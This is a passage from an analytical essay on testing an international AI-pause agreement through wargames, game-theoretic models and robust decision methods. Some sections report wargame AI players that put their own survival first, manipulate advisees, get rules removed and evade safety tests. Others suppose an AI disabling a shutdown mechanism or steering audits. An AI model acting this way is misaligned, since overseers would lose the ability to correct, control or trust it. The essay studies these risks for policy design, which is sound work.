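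Very little evidence compares current models directly with human players. Lamparth's team compared older models with people. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, and the attachés in the Arctic game judged whether the model's play was plausible, which is a lower standard than matching the moves Russia would have made. A designer could start to fill this gap by having former officials and models play the smelter turn under the same conditions, then comparing how often each group restarted training and each group's estimates of how likely it was that Beijing was guilty. Close agreement would show only that the models resemble former officials in a game, but a large difference would be a good reason not to use the models as substitutes.

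### Finding flaws and estimating probabilities

The best use of model players is to find faults in the agreement's text. Suppose a model playing Beijing refuses the smelter inspection on the grounds that the Council needs China's consent to approve one. A lawyer can check this against the articles in a few minutes, and the flaw is real whether or not the model behaves like a Chinese official. A lawyer can also check whether a party could use up the year's inspections early, or whether a deadline expires before the evidence can arrive. Running the game a thousand times helps because a fault has to appear in only one run for the designer to find it.

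Even a model's mistakes can help. In the Arctic game, the simulated Russia claimed a safety zone under a convention that gave it no such right, but the claim was plausible enough that the allies debated how to answer it. Real governments also make weak legal claims, so a drafter who saw this happen in a simulated AI agreement could add a procedure for quickly deciding whether a claimed right exists.

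If no run finds a fault, that is much weaker evidence that the text is sound. Models that share a blind spot will miss the same flaw every time, and they may be least inventive about the newest parts of the agreement, where they have less published material to draw on.

Repeated runs do not show how likely a real agreement is to collapse. If an agreement collapses in 30 of 100 runs, the 30 per cent describes one model with one brief, one menu and one adjudicator. The studies above show that a deadline, a stated goal or a single sentence can change behaviour enough to make any such number meaningless as a forecast. League and Dawson reasonably reply that models should be compared with human players, who are also idiosyncratic, and not with perfection. That is a good argument for using models alongside people, but not for treating the collapse rate as a probability.

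A more promising defence is that a designer can ignore the 30 per cent itself and look only at how it changes between two versions of a clause. If the models are too aggressive under both versions, the error might cancel out, but not if the clause works through behaviour that the models get wrong. An amnesty for parties that report their own violations, for example, would fit well with Baker and colleagues' idea of mandatory self-reporting. A frightened government that had just discovered an illegal project at one of its companies might welcome it. But players like Payne's, which never made even a symbolic concession, might never use the amnesty, and the clause would then look worthless when the designer compared runs with and without it.

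## Replaying the agreement with less rational parties

Ministers might refuse an amnesty that would serve them, just as Payne's models refused every concession. Most of the calculations so far rule this out because they treat each government as a rational actor. That assumption has four parts: a state has one decision-maker, its goals stay the same, its beliefs are consistent and follow the evidence, and it chooses whatever best serves its goals. A designer can drop one part at a time and replay the agreement with the same text, opening position and odds, so that any change in the result comes from the parties.

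| Assumption | How it can fail | Change for the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker | An agency or company acts on its own | Different players give orders and carry them out |
| Stable goals | A new leader takes office | Replace a player halfway through |
| Consistent beliefs | A team explains away a clean inspection | Record the team's estimates before and after each report |
| Choices that serve the goals | A leader retaliates for an insult | Add an event that changes nobody's payoffs |

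The political scientist Graham Allison made the classic case against relying on this assumption in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban missile crisis. He objected that an imaginative analyst can always find a goal that makes a government's past action look rational, so the assumption doesn't rule out any action in advance. Allison therefore explained the crisis in three ways: as the choices of unified governments, as the work of organisations following their routines, and as the result of bargaining among leaders who wanted different things.

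### Pride, elections and short terms

A reader of the AI Futures Project's essay on scenario scrutiny argued that asking whether the world is in equilibrium makes little sense under a president like Trump, whose tariffs and export controls seem to follow ego or whim. If Xi Jinping mocked Trump's AI programme on national television, the reader wrote, the two countries' incentives would hardly change but American policy would shift massively. A designer can test this by giving half the pairs of teams a televised insult in month 13, just before the smelter report, and the other half a dull trade announcement. If the insulted teams restart training more often, pride has changed the result. Saving face should count in the payoffs only if the designer includes it before play, since adding it afterwards to call the restart rational is the move Allison complained about.

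Elections can give a leader different goals from the country's. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. They acknowledge that they leave out domestic political competition, which may lead an American governing party to sacrifice the nation's long-term interest to win the next presidential election.

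Gan's formulas show how much this could matter. Suppose a president expects any AI catastrophe to happen under a successor and so ignores the risk. With Gan's other values unchanged, cooperation is worth 2.8 to this president, an unanswered breakout 4.2 and a race 2.2. Deterring a breakout with a 12-month response window then takes 0.100 findings per month, but the president's small gain from cooperation justifies only 0.022. Even if the president only halves each risk, deterrence takes 0.058 findings per month and the gain justifies 0.039. No agreement is possible in either case, although the country's interests haven't changed.

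A commitment can also end when a new president takes office. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required AI developers to share safety test results with the government, as a sign that states increasingly fear losing control of AI. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Plan A would have to outlast at least two American presidential elections. According to *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Plan A's authors put the chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 per cent. That is about 6 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly. If all the risk fell on two changes of president, each would carry a 28 per cent risk, and a game that ended before the first would miss it. A rerun should therefore include a handover halfway through, in which the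 president's player leaves the room and a newcomer takes over with a two-page briefing and a campaign promise that the agreement makes hard to keep.

### States whose agencies and companies disagree

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission, and Washington had to decide whether Moscow had chosen to escalate. An AI agreement would create many chances to mistake a company's actions for its government's decision, because companies own most of the chips and run most of the training.

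In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that governments guide their companies' choices, though they acknowledge that states, firms and researchers are running several overlapping races. The assumption matters a great deal over a long pause. Suppose both governments comply perfectly, but each has three leading companies, and each company has a 3 per cent chance per year of breaking the rules on its own. The chance of at least one breach is 17 per cent in a year and 60 per cent in five. In a model with two rational states that both prefer to comply, the chance would be zero.

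In a rerun, company players should have their own aims, such as keeping investors or beating a domestic rival, and a secret move each turn. Exercises like RAND's already include several department heads, but those players only recommend a response. In the rerun, the agencies would also have to carry it out. When a cabinet orders a company to stop training, the player running the company decides how to interpret "stop", and the other government sees only what the company does.

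Organisations also limit what a cabinet can order quickly. Allison argues that leaders in a crisis mostly choose among plans their organisations have already prepared. In 1962 the US Air Force couldn't promise that an air strike would destroy all the missiles, while the Navy had a blockade plan ready. A designer can reproduce this by giving each agency a list of prepared actions and delaying anything else by several weeks. If an American cyber command has a plan to sabotage the smelter but no department has one for a limited, reversible restart of training, the cabinet may choose sabotage because it is available. Drafters could therefore require each party to prepare mild responses in advance.

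Governments and companies may also make agreements that harm everyone else. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan says it is easy to prefer a central institution to messy competition if you treat the institution as a "point mass", a single body with no internal parts. A commenter on the critique argues that whoever carries out a plan for safe AI would rationally prefer a version that gave them more power. Plan A, for example, includes a promise to some consumers that data centres won't store what they ask an AI. Both governments could drop that promise while obeying every compute limit, and in a game with only two teams this would count as a success. Adding a legislature or press team that could expose such changes and make them politically damaging would show whether the promise survives.

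### Reading the other side wrongly

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe, and to see a rival as more unified and deliberate than it is. If a rogue Chinese company hid chips, such leaders would think Beijing had planned it.

Jervis contrasted two views of hostility. In the first, the rival is an aggressor whom only firmness will stop. In the second, both sides are frightened, and firmness makes the rival more frightened and more dangerous. Acting on the wrong view does harm. Abraham and colleagues draw on his later work on the security dilemma, in which a country that arms for its own safety threatens others, especially when they can't tell offensive from defensive capabilities. Outsiders can't easily tell which kind a cluster of AI chips provides, since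 the same hardware can be used to improve cyber defences or plan attacks.

A game can measure whether players learn from reassuring evidence. Suppose an American team thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing is cheating, and inspectors then find nothing. If the inspection would catch cheating 60 per cent of the time and never produces a false alarm, the team should lower its estimate to about 15 per cent. A team that stays at 30, or takes the clean report as proof of good concealment, is behaving as Jervis described. Drafters would then gain little from more inspections of the same kind, and might do better to let the suspicious side choose the inspectors or the site.

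### When the parties disagree about AI

Some disagreements about AI don't come from errors that better inspections could correct. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028 to show what it thinks America must do to stay ahead, including restricting China's access to chips. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States become resilient enough to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it. A government persuaded by either position could read the MIRI draft carefully and see little reason to sign it.

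Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive, then a race raises the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. They conclude that the parties face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to cooperate if it could trust the other to do so. That may be right for governments that accept these premises, but two governments with different premises won't face the same dilemma.

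The table gives the thresholds from Roussel and colleagues' formulas for two countries with equal capabilities. A country that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, and one that pauses accepts none. The harm from losing control is expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely, so 5 means that a catastrophe would be five times as bad as winning safely would be good.

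| What both believe about the race | Race whatever the rival does | Pause only if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, and a small advantage usually wins | Cost below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, but the result is less certain | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| The loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, and a small advantage usually wins | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

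Roussel and colleagues give both countries the same cost, but the formulas also work with different costs. Suppose Washington puts the cost at 1 and Beijing puts it at 5. In the first row, Washington races whatever Beijing does, so Beijing, which would have joined a mutual pause, races too. In the second row, Beijing pauses whatever Washington does, and Washington pauses too. In the third, each will pause if it trusts the other. The two governments disagree equally about the danger in every row, but their view of how decisive a lead would be changes. Persuading a sceptical government that winning is uncertain, or that losing is tolerable, could therefore do as much for an agreement as persuading it that AI is dangerous.

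Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising, citing expert statements, polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, and Trump's rejection in Shenzhen of global AI rules shows how little public worry may constrain a president. The evidence for China is even thinner. The critic of Plan A suspects that it assumes Chinese leaders will come to share its authors' beliefs about AI.

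In a rerun, the designer could write each cabinet member's view of AI on a private card. A finance minister might believe AI will be an ordinary industry, while a security chief expects it to determine which countries are most powerful this century. Before negotiations begin, each team writes down what the proposed deal is worth to it and what it thinks the deal is worth to its rival. If Washington's guess about the deal's value to Beijing is far from Beijing's own answer, the negotiators should deal with that disagreement first.

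### AI systems as players

Unlike the weapons covered by earlier arms agreements, an advanced AI system may pursue aims its developers did not intend, and nobody can yet reliably determine a system's aims by inspecting it. In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, one person plays the AI systems, whose goals are drawn at random from a distribution that includes harmless, dangerous and mixed aims.

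In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in an exercise based on *AI 2027*. About a dozen people took part, and each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which the AI grew more capable. Dice rolls determined the AI's values. It wasn't evil, but it would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity if it couldn't have both.

Drawing the AI's goals at random prevents the designer from deciding the result by writing a friendly or hostile AI, although the chosen distribution can still determine the average. Suppose an agreement holds in 80 per cent of games when the AI's goals are harmless and 30 per cent when they aren't. It holds in 55 per cent overall if both kinds of goals are equally likely, but in 40 per cent if only a fifth of the goals drawn are harmless. Since nobody knows the true proportions, the designer should report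 the two results separately. Adler also points out that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence would devise. An agreement's collapse under a human player's plan is therefore a serious warning, but its survival is weaker evidence that it would hold against a superintelligence.

An AI player won't always oppose a pause. One organiser of such exercises recalls a game in which all the AI systems had unintended goals but refused to build a much smarter successor, because they didn't expect to be able to control it.

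*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) sets out a simple game between an AI system and human authorities. The authorities either trust the system or shut it down pre-emptively, and the system either cooperates or fights. The game has two equilibria, one in which neither side attacks and one in which both do. An agreement could push the players towards either. A system that valued its own survival might see Plan A's threat to destroy data centres as a threat to itself and try to disable the mechanism. The teams should have to consider this before they install the mechanism.

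Treating AI as one player has a serious weakness, though. A reader of one participant's account of the AI Futures Project games objected that future AI systems will probably take most of their goals from their instructions, so copies of the same model could have different goals. The reader expected thousands or millions of sets of goals, and thought a game with one to four was far too simple. The reply was that copies working for the same company have much the same instructions. In the game under discussion, one company's systems made up 20 per cent of the AI population at first and slightly more than half at one point, and the five largest groups held about 90 per cent of the world's computing power. A few factions therefore seemed a reasonable approximation.

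That answer works for the question of who could take over the world, but a hidden breach needs far less power. A minor faction with a tenth of the remaining computing power would have 1 per cent of the world's total, four times the share that Plan A's scenario gives a Chinese covert project. A rerun should include at least one small faction with its own instructions, and perhaps another that might report it. Players should also be able to win or lose control of the instructions. During a power struggle at an American company in the same game, it became important who physically held the computers and could rewrite the AI systems' instructions.

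### AI systems as advisers

Governments will probably use AI to interpret the evidence of a breach. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests based on classic games, includes a scenario in which a defence minister asks for advice while their country negotiates limits on autonomous weapons with a rival. Grok 4.1 Fast advised the minister to accelerate, while Claude Opus 4.5 advised a limit. These answers show that a cabinet's choice of AI adviser could decide its policy, though one answer from each of two older models can't show which company's systems are more warlike.

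If both governments use the same AI model for advice, they may make the same mistakes. Suppose an adviser wrongly recommends a restart in 10 per cent of ambiguous cases. With two independent advisers, both governments get bad advice in 1 per cent of those cases, but if the advisers share every error, both get it in 10 per cent. A designer could run the smelter turn with no AI advisers, with separate ones, and with one person secretly advising both teams. Comparing the teams' orders would show how much the advice changed the players' decisions and whether they checked it.

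An AI adviser might also pursue its own aims. The participant in the AI Futures Project games reports that once the AI systems were capable enough, every important player needed their advice, and the systems used any conflict between people to advance their own goals. An AI could effectively take over by persuasion early in a game, before it was superhumanly persuasive. People under its influence might also rewrite the document that sets out how it should behave, removing rules it had followed but didn't want. In one game, company safety tests missed the danger because they mainly looked for blatant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided anyway. The participant doubts that real systems will be as persuasive as they are in these games, where the person playing the AI has to persuade only a few colleagues in an afternoon.

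The rerun could test this using the MIRI draft's emergency power, which lets the Director-General change a compute limit at once, based on tests that AI systems may help run. The AI player could argue for a higher limit while choosing which results the Director-General sees. In half the games, the rules could require that the decision be made by people who had not consulted the system, using tests it had not handled. A reader of the AI Futures Project's list of open problems makes a related point about inspections, which is that if an audit covers only what a system reports, and the system can steer the audit, a cheat will exploit that.

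### What rational models are good for

Rational-actor theory is a useful test of an agreement because it exposes incentives to cheat. The reader who complained about Trump would give up that test for any country that had not reliably followed the theory's predictions. But an agreement that gives a calculating leader a reason to cheat depends on luck to hold. If each new leader has a 30 per cent chance of being calculating, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of the next six will be.

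Agreements can also fail when every party judges the situation correctly. Gan cites work by the economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas showing that fully informed parties may fight because an advantage won now will keep benefiting the winner later. Blaming every collapse on irrational leaders would leave such incentives in place.

"Needs luck" may be slightly too strong, though. Avenhaus and Canty observed that inspected parties nearly always comply, and the routines Allison described may help explain why. Once thousands of officials register chips every month, a leader who wants to cheat has to get some of them to stop. Drafters can reasonably hope for this inertia, but they shouldn't rely on it to make up for terms that reward cheating. They also shouldn't assume that terms are safe just because they pass the rational test.

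### An agreement that fails because of one wrong guess

In one example, Gan's two countries start a pause, each with a 12-month response window. Their monitoring produces 0.04 findings per month, somewhat more than deterrence requires. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 2.5. A country that cheats while the other complies can expect 2.36. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 1.08, so compliance leaves 1.42, well above the 1.0 they would get by never signing, and the agreement passes both of Gan's tests.

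After the signing, a Chinese leader gives a speech dismissing fears of AI as foreign propaganda. He doesn't believe this and says it for a domestic audience, but American analysts think he means it and conclude that Beijing sees no risk in racing. They assign Beijing the same payoffs as the president who ignored catastrophe: 2.8 for cooperating, 4.2 for an unanswered breakout and 2.2 for a race. With those payoffs, Beijing can expect 3.44 from cheating, so Washington assumes it will cheat.

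If Beijing is going to advance, Washington can expect a payoff of 0.75 from pausing and 1.0 from racing. Washington starts training in secret. Beijing, which had meant to comply, finds out and restarts its own training. Each country now gets 1.0 from the race but has already spent 1.08 on monitoring, so both end up at −0.08, worse off than they would have been without an agreement.

Washington's calculation was correct except for its guess about Beijing. When monitoring produces 0.04 findings per month, Washington does better by racing if it thinks the chance that Beijing will cheat is above 36 per cent. The same threshold applies to Beijing, so learning of Washington's suspicion could be enough to make it race first. More monitoring lets the agreement survive more suspicion, but it also has drawbacks.

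| Findings per month | Highest suspicion at which pausing still pays | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0319 | 0% | 1.64 |
| 0.04 | 36% | 1.42 |
| 0.05 | 57% | 1.15 |
| 0.0556 | 64% | 1.00 |

Any doubt is enough to end the pause at 0.0319, the lowest level that deters cheating. Gan's rational countries would both prefer that level because neither has doubts to guard against.

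A modeller could build the doubts into the equations, as Weissenberger did with a partner of unknown type. The case is therefore more an argument against assuming that the parties understand one another than against modelling them mathematically. Abraham and colleagues also make that assumption, giving both countries the same information and view of the risks. They conclude that racing will remain attractive until coordination is based on common knowledge of the dangers. The Chinese leader's speech destroyed that common knowledge without changing what either government feared.

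One way to restore it is to send a signal that an insincere government would lose by sending. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a country on the verge of a decisive advantage tries to show that it won't use it against a rival's sovereignty, so that the rival has no reason to attack first. In the worked case, accepting the monitoring could serve as the signal. At 0.04 findings per month, a Beijing that dismissed the danger could still gain by signing and then cheating. At 0.05, it would expect 1.95 from doing so, less than the 2.2 it would get by refusing to sign and racing openly. A Beijing that feared AI would still accept, so Washington could infer from its signature that it took the danger seriously.

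That inference depends on Beijing weighing what it would gain and lose by signing, but a leader who wanted the signing ceremony might sign anyway. A designer could play the speech with both levels of monitoring and ask the American players, before and after the signing, how likely they think Beijing is to cheat. If the stricter monitoring doesn't lower their estimates, drafters shouldn't count on the signature to reassure anyone.

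## Judging the results and revising the agreement

Suppose ten pairs of teams play the version of the pause that includes the Chinese leader's speech, and the pause survives every time. A fragile agreement could produce the same result. If each game independently has a probability *p* of ending in collapse, the chance of ten survivals is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is still 5 per cent when *p* is 26 per cent. By the usual 95 per cent standard, then, ten games without a collapse can't rule out an agreement that fails one time in four.

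### What a number of games can support

| Games without a collapse | Highest collapse rate they leave open (95 per cent bound) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 43 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

One game in which the agreement holds shows almost nothing, but one collapse shows that it can fail under the game's rules. The drafters can then trace the moves back to the clause that failed, though they still have to check whether the rules were at fault, for example because the adjudicator let a team hide a million chips overnight. A collapse also doesn't show how often the agreement would fail, since one collapse in ten games is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 0.3 to 45 per cent.

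Games that share an adjudicator aren't fully independent. Three facilitators ran the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators regularly exchanged lessons. If a fifth of the variation in outcomes came from who ran the game, and each facilitator ran about 14 games, the 43 games would provide as much information as about 12 independent ones. If an agreement had survived all 43, its true collapse rate could then be as high as 22 per cent, compared with 7 per cent if the games were fully independent.

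Running more games also doesn't correct a wrong model. Suppose real governments would break an agreement 40 per cent of the time, but something in the game's rules lowers the rate to 10 per cent. One collapse in ten games gives a range of 0.3 to 45 per cent, which includes the true figure, but 100 collapses in a thousand games narrow the range to 8 to 12 per cent and exclude it. The larger study is more misleading because its precision gives the drafters a reason to trust it.

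A finding may also depend on very few of a game's events. Epstein re-judged nine scripted games about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. One published finding, that the parties adopted a condition on releasing future agents, depended on 190 of the 378 rulings and held in all nine games under every adjudicator's first set of rulings. Another, that the next generation of agents took up its predecessors' work, depended on only 15 rulings. It held in six games as published and in all nine under a panel of four AI judges, and the number of games in which it held changed whenever Epstein had a judge rule a second time.

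Epstein therefore recommends counting the rulings behind a conclusion before asking how good the judge is, though he offers this as a hypothesis drawn from four findings. In a test of an AI agreement, each collapse might follow from a single ruling, such as whether the first inspection found anything. Ten games would then contain only ten rulings that mattered, however long they took to play.

### How a game can mislead

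*Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports on a workshop of 17 experienced wargamers. One team listed what makes an honest game useful, and the other worked out how to design a game that would deceive the official who had commissioned it. The report also cites three conditions present in nearly all scientific fraud: the researchers think they already know the answer, they are under career pressure, and nobody expects to reproduce their experiments exactly. A group that has spent a year writing a treaty and then tests it in a game could easily meet all three. The lists come from practitioners' discussions, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

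Designers who favour the agreement can bias the game without lying. They can end it before a covert project could finish, leave out rival proposals, or put their own colleagues on the adjudication team. One sign of bias is an agreement that survives even when a team's only task is to break it. Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend that the sponsor play the opposing side, and never its own side or the adjudicator. Plan A's authors, for example, would play a government trying to cheat on Plan A, since they probably know its weak points better than anyone.

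The same workshop advised designers to keep a game close to the sponsor's preconceptions so that the sponsor will accept the result, but not to let those preconceptions drive the design. That will be difficult when a preconception itself needs testing, such as a belief that Beijing knows it is behind.

Of the 35 Intelligence Rising games that weren't fully remote, 28 took place in Britain or the United States and none in China. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI or were training to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this made the play more realistic. It probably did for the technology, but having like-minded participants may also have narrowed the range of political choices. If survey answers collected before play predict a team's decisions better than the evidence it receives during play, the results mostly reflect who was invited.

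*Adjudication* (Downes-Martin, 2013) argues that common methods of adjudication become unreliable on new problems, for which little experience or data exists. It gives two main causes: designers treat adjudicators as impartial when they are really the dominant players, and they treat the players' decisions as the game's main product. An AI agreement is a new problem of this kind, so the adjudicator may be supplying the outcome, and notetakers should record the adjudicator's reasons as carefully as the players'.

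The overall collapse rate can hide an adjudicator's influence. Epstein's panel of AI judges reversed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the published rules had produced, but the number of successful moves rose by only eight because most of the changes cancelled out. Two adjudicators could similarly report the same number of collapses while disagreeing about which games collapsed. A designer should have both adjudicators rule on the same moves with the same die rolls, then compare their rulings one by one.

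Players in a wargame have nothing real to lose, such as an election or a city. League and Dawson believe this sort of setting biases players towards action, which would make agreements collapse more often in the game than in reality. But players also give up imaginary chips more easily than a government would give up real ones, which would make them sign agreements too readily. A designer can measure the first bias by including a quiet turn, in which no evidence justifies a response, and counting the teams that do something drastic anyway.

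**Secrecy.** Officials who know how a government would really respond may be unable to discuss it outside a classified game. But if outsiders can't see the rules, they can't tell whether an agreement collapsed because of the treaty's terms or because of an umpire's odd ruling. The report on Proud Prophet, for example, is heavily redacted. Downes-Martin and colleagues also list classification as a tool for deliberate deception, because it can stop players and analysts from comparing what they know. They recommend an independent review board that can reject assumptions. For a classified game, its members would need clearance.

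### The pull of a vivid story

People judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that writing a detailed scenario can have this effect on the writer, and says that anchoring on one scenario is perhaps the greatest risk of its method. A game could have a stronger effect, since players spend hours acting out the events.

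In an experiment reported in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave the higher estimate, although a break for any reason must be at least as likely as a break that follows an invasion.

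To look for the same error after the smelter game, designers could ask some players how likely Washington is to restart training for any reason, and others how likely it is to restart after a suspicious report about a smelter. If the first group's average answer is 15 per cent and the second's is 20 per cent, the story has distorted the players' judgement. Asking the same questions before play would show how much of the error came from the game.

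The AI Futures Project tries to limit this effect by writing several scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points. This works only if the scenarios are written with similar care. A 50-page success scenario beside a one-page failure scenario would probably leave readers more confident in the success.

### Making the results easier to check

Designers should fix the criteria for success before the first game, including how many measures they will use. If they compare two equivalent versions of an agreement on 20 independent measures, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one measure will show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 per cent level. They could choose one main measure, such as whether a compliant government restarts training, and use the results on the other 19 only to suggest what to test in later games.

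Having rival teams design the games is a stronger check. Supporters and critics of Plan A could each build a game from the same text, agree on the criteria, and publish their briefs, odds and records. If the agreement fails at the same clause in both games, the designers' sympathies probably don't explain the failure. If it fails only in the critics' game, the two teams can swap one rule at a time until they find the one that causes the failure. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would also like other teams to build their own AI games so that people can compare the lessons.

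Perhaps the most neglected check is a comparison game without the agreement. Suppose four out of ten games end in armed conflict with the agreement in force, and seven out of ten without it. The agreement may have helped, even though it often failed to prevent conflict. But ten games of each kind are too few to be confident. If the agreement made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 18 per cent of the time. With 40 games of each kind and the same proportions, the figure would be below 1 per cent.

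Wargame results are easier to compare when fewer things vary between games. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes the International Crisis War Game, a three-hour exercise about how cyberattacks on nuclear command systems might affect the risk of nuclear war. Experts play a national security cabinet, and researchers vary particular features of the crisis to see how the cabinet's decisions on nuclear weapons change. The countries are invented and the opponent behaves the same way each time, which makes the teams' decisions comparable but the game somewhat less realistic.

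A designer could do the same with the smelter case by scripting Beijing's replies. But scripted replies won't reveal a way to cheat that the designer hasn't thought of, so this format is better for comparing two clauses than for finding unknown weaknesses.

### Testing several versions across many futures

Even a large set of games covers only a few assumptions. Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed for problems where nobody can agree on the probabilities, covers many more. Analysts use a model to test several versions of a plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and look for the conditions in which each version fails. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) distinguishes a robust policy, which is good enough across many futures, from an optimal policy, which is best for a single future.

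As a small example, Gan's formulas can be applied to 27 combinations of values: monitoring costs half as much as he assumes, the same or twice as much; an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2, 3.6 or 4.0; and restarting takes no time, one month or two months. The agreement lasts at least a year in 11 of the 27. It lasts that long in all nine combinations where monitoring costs half as much as Gan assumes, and in none where it costs twice as much. At the cost he assumes, it lasts a year only if a breakout is worth 3.2 and restarting takes no more than a month.

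The result suggests that cheaper monitoring would protect the agreement against more of these uncertainties than faster restarts would. It doesn't mean the agreement has an 11 in 27 chance of lasting a year, because the values were chosen for convenience and may not be equally likely.

Analysts can also use the method to choose between versions of an agreement. Suppose nobody knows whether the response window will be 12, 10, 8 or 6 months. The table uses Gan's payoffs to compare three fixed levels of monitoring with an adjustable version. Under the adjustable version, the countries spend 0.1 (an invented figure) on measuring the window, then set monitoring to match it, or abandon the agreement if the window is too short. If monitoring is too weak to deter cheating, both countries race and lose what they spent on monitoring.

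| Version | 12 months | 10 months | 8 months | 6 months | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 findings per month | 1.64 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.28 |
| 0.04 findings per month | 1.42 | 1.42 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 1.23 |
| 0.05 findings per month | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | −0.35 | 1.35 |
| Adjustable | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| No agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

Regret is how far a version falls short of the best option in the same column. With a 10-month window, for example, the lowest level of monitoring yields 0.14 when another version would have yielded 1.42, so its regret is 1.28. Minimising the maximum regret favours the adjustable agreement. A more cautious rule, max-min, picks the option with the best worst case, which here is no agreement. That choice would give up a possible gain of 0.54 to avoid a possible loss of 0.10. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated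 Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods for climate economics, describes max-min decisions as often too conservative.

Climate researchers have used the regret rule on a much larger scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) takes the best policy under each of 100 model structures and compares how far each policy falls short under the other structures. In that study, the most robust policy cuts emissions faster.

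*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends a similar approach for governments preparing for AI emergencies. They would prioritize measures that help in many futures or protect cheaply against the worst ones, and review their choices when events cross thresholds agreed in advance. Otherwise, they may plan only for whichever risk is getting attention, or for a narrow or biased set of futures.

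There is a good case for applying this approach to AI agreements. Five uncertain factors with three possible values each produce 243 combinations, and a planner who writes five scenarios covers about 2 per cent of them. Nobody can yet say with confidence which combinations are likely, so preparing thoroughly for those five could leave the agreement exposed to the rest.

But the analysis depends on a usable model. Gan's model has no false alarms, elections or disobedient companies, so it can't produce a collapse caused by a speech. Games can show which of these factors to add. Even then, the answer can depend on which futures the analyst includes. If the adjustable version weren't available, monitoring at 0.05 findings per month would have the smallest maximum regret, at 0.49, when the six-month window was left out. With that window included, having no agreement would be the best choice. The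 method is therefore most useful for clauses that set quantities, such as inspection rates and notice periods, and less useful for questions of trust.

### From a failure to a new clause

Downes-Martin and colleagues complain that decision-makers rarely read the full report of a game and prefer the quick briefing right after play. Drafters need more detail than that briefing provides, because they have to connect each failure to a clause and check whether the new wording works.

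| Failure | Clause to revise | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| The response window shrinks until cheating pays | Inspection standards that tighten on set dates | Start games just before each increase, when the standard is weakest |
| A government restarts training after an ambiguous alarm | A graduated response with a deadline for each step | Replay with innocent and guilty sites; count wrongful restarts and missed cheats |
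| A party has nothing to offer | Side payments, or a commitment to begin talks earlier | Check whether both sides beat their fallbacks; replay from an earlier date |
| One party blocks an inspection of itself | An inspection goes ahead unless the limit on visits has been reached | Play both rules with the same die rolls |
| An outsider builds a data centre before a signatory can withdraw | A notice period tied to current construction times | Halve the construction time and replay |

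In Gan's example, a fixed standard of 0.04 findings per month stops deterring cheating after about eight months. The drafters could instead require 0.038 at signing, 0.045 from month 6 and 0.054 from month 12. Each level would deter cheating until the next increase, and the last would do so until month 18. A fixed standard of 0.054 would also deter cheating until month 18, but the parties would bear the burden of that higher standard from the first day.

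Fixed dates are clear, but the schedule would tighten too late if computing power doubled every three months instead of every six. The agreement could bring the next date forward whenever the registered chip stock passed an agreed level. Hidden chips wouldn't count towards that level, so the parties would still need a regular review in case the trigger failed.

The graduated response helps with false alarms but uses up part of the response window. If it added two months to a restart, the monitoring needed at signing would rise by a fifth, from 0.032 to 0.038 findings per month. By month 12, the parties would need about 0.058, which is more than either would pay for in Gan's model. Drafters who tested the two revisions separately could approve both and still have an agreement that fails within a year, so they should retest the whole text after each change.

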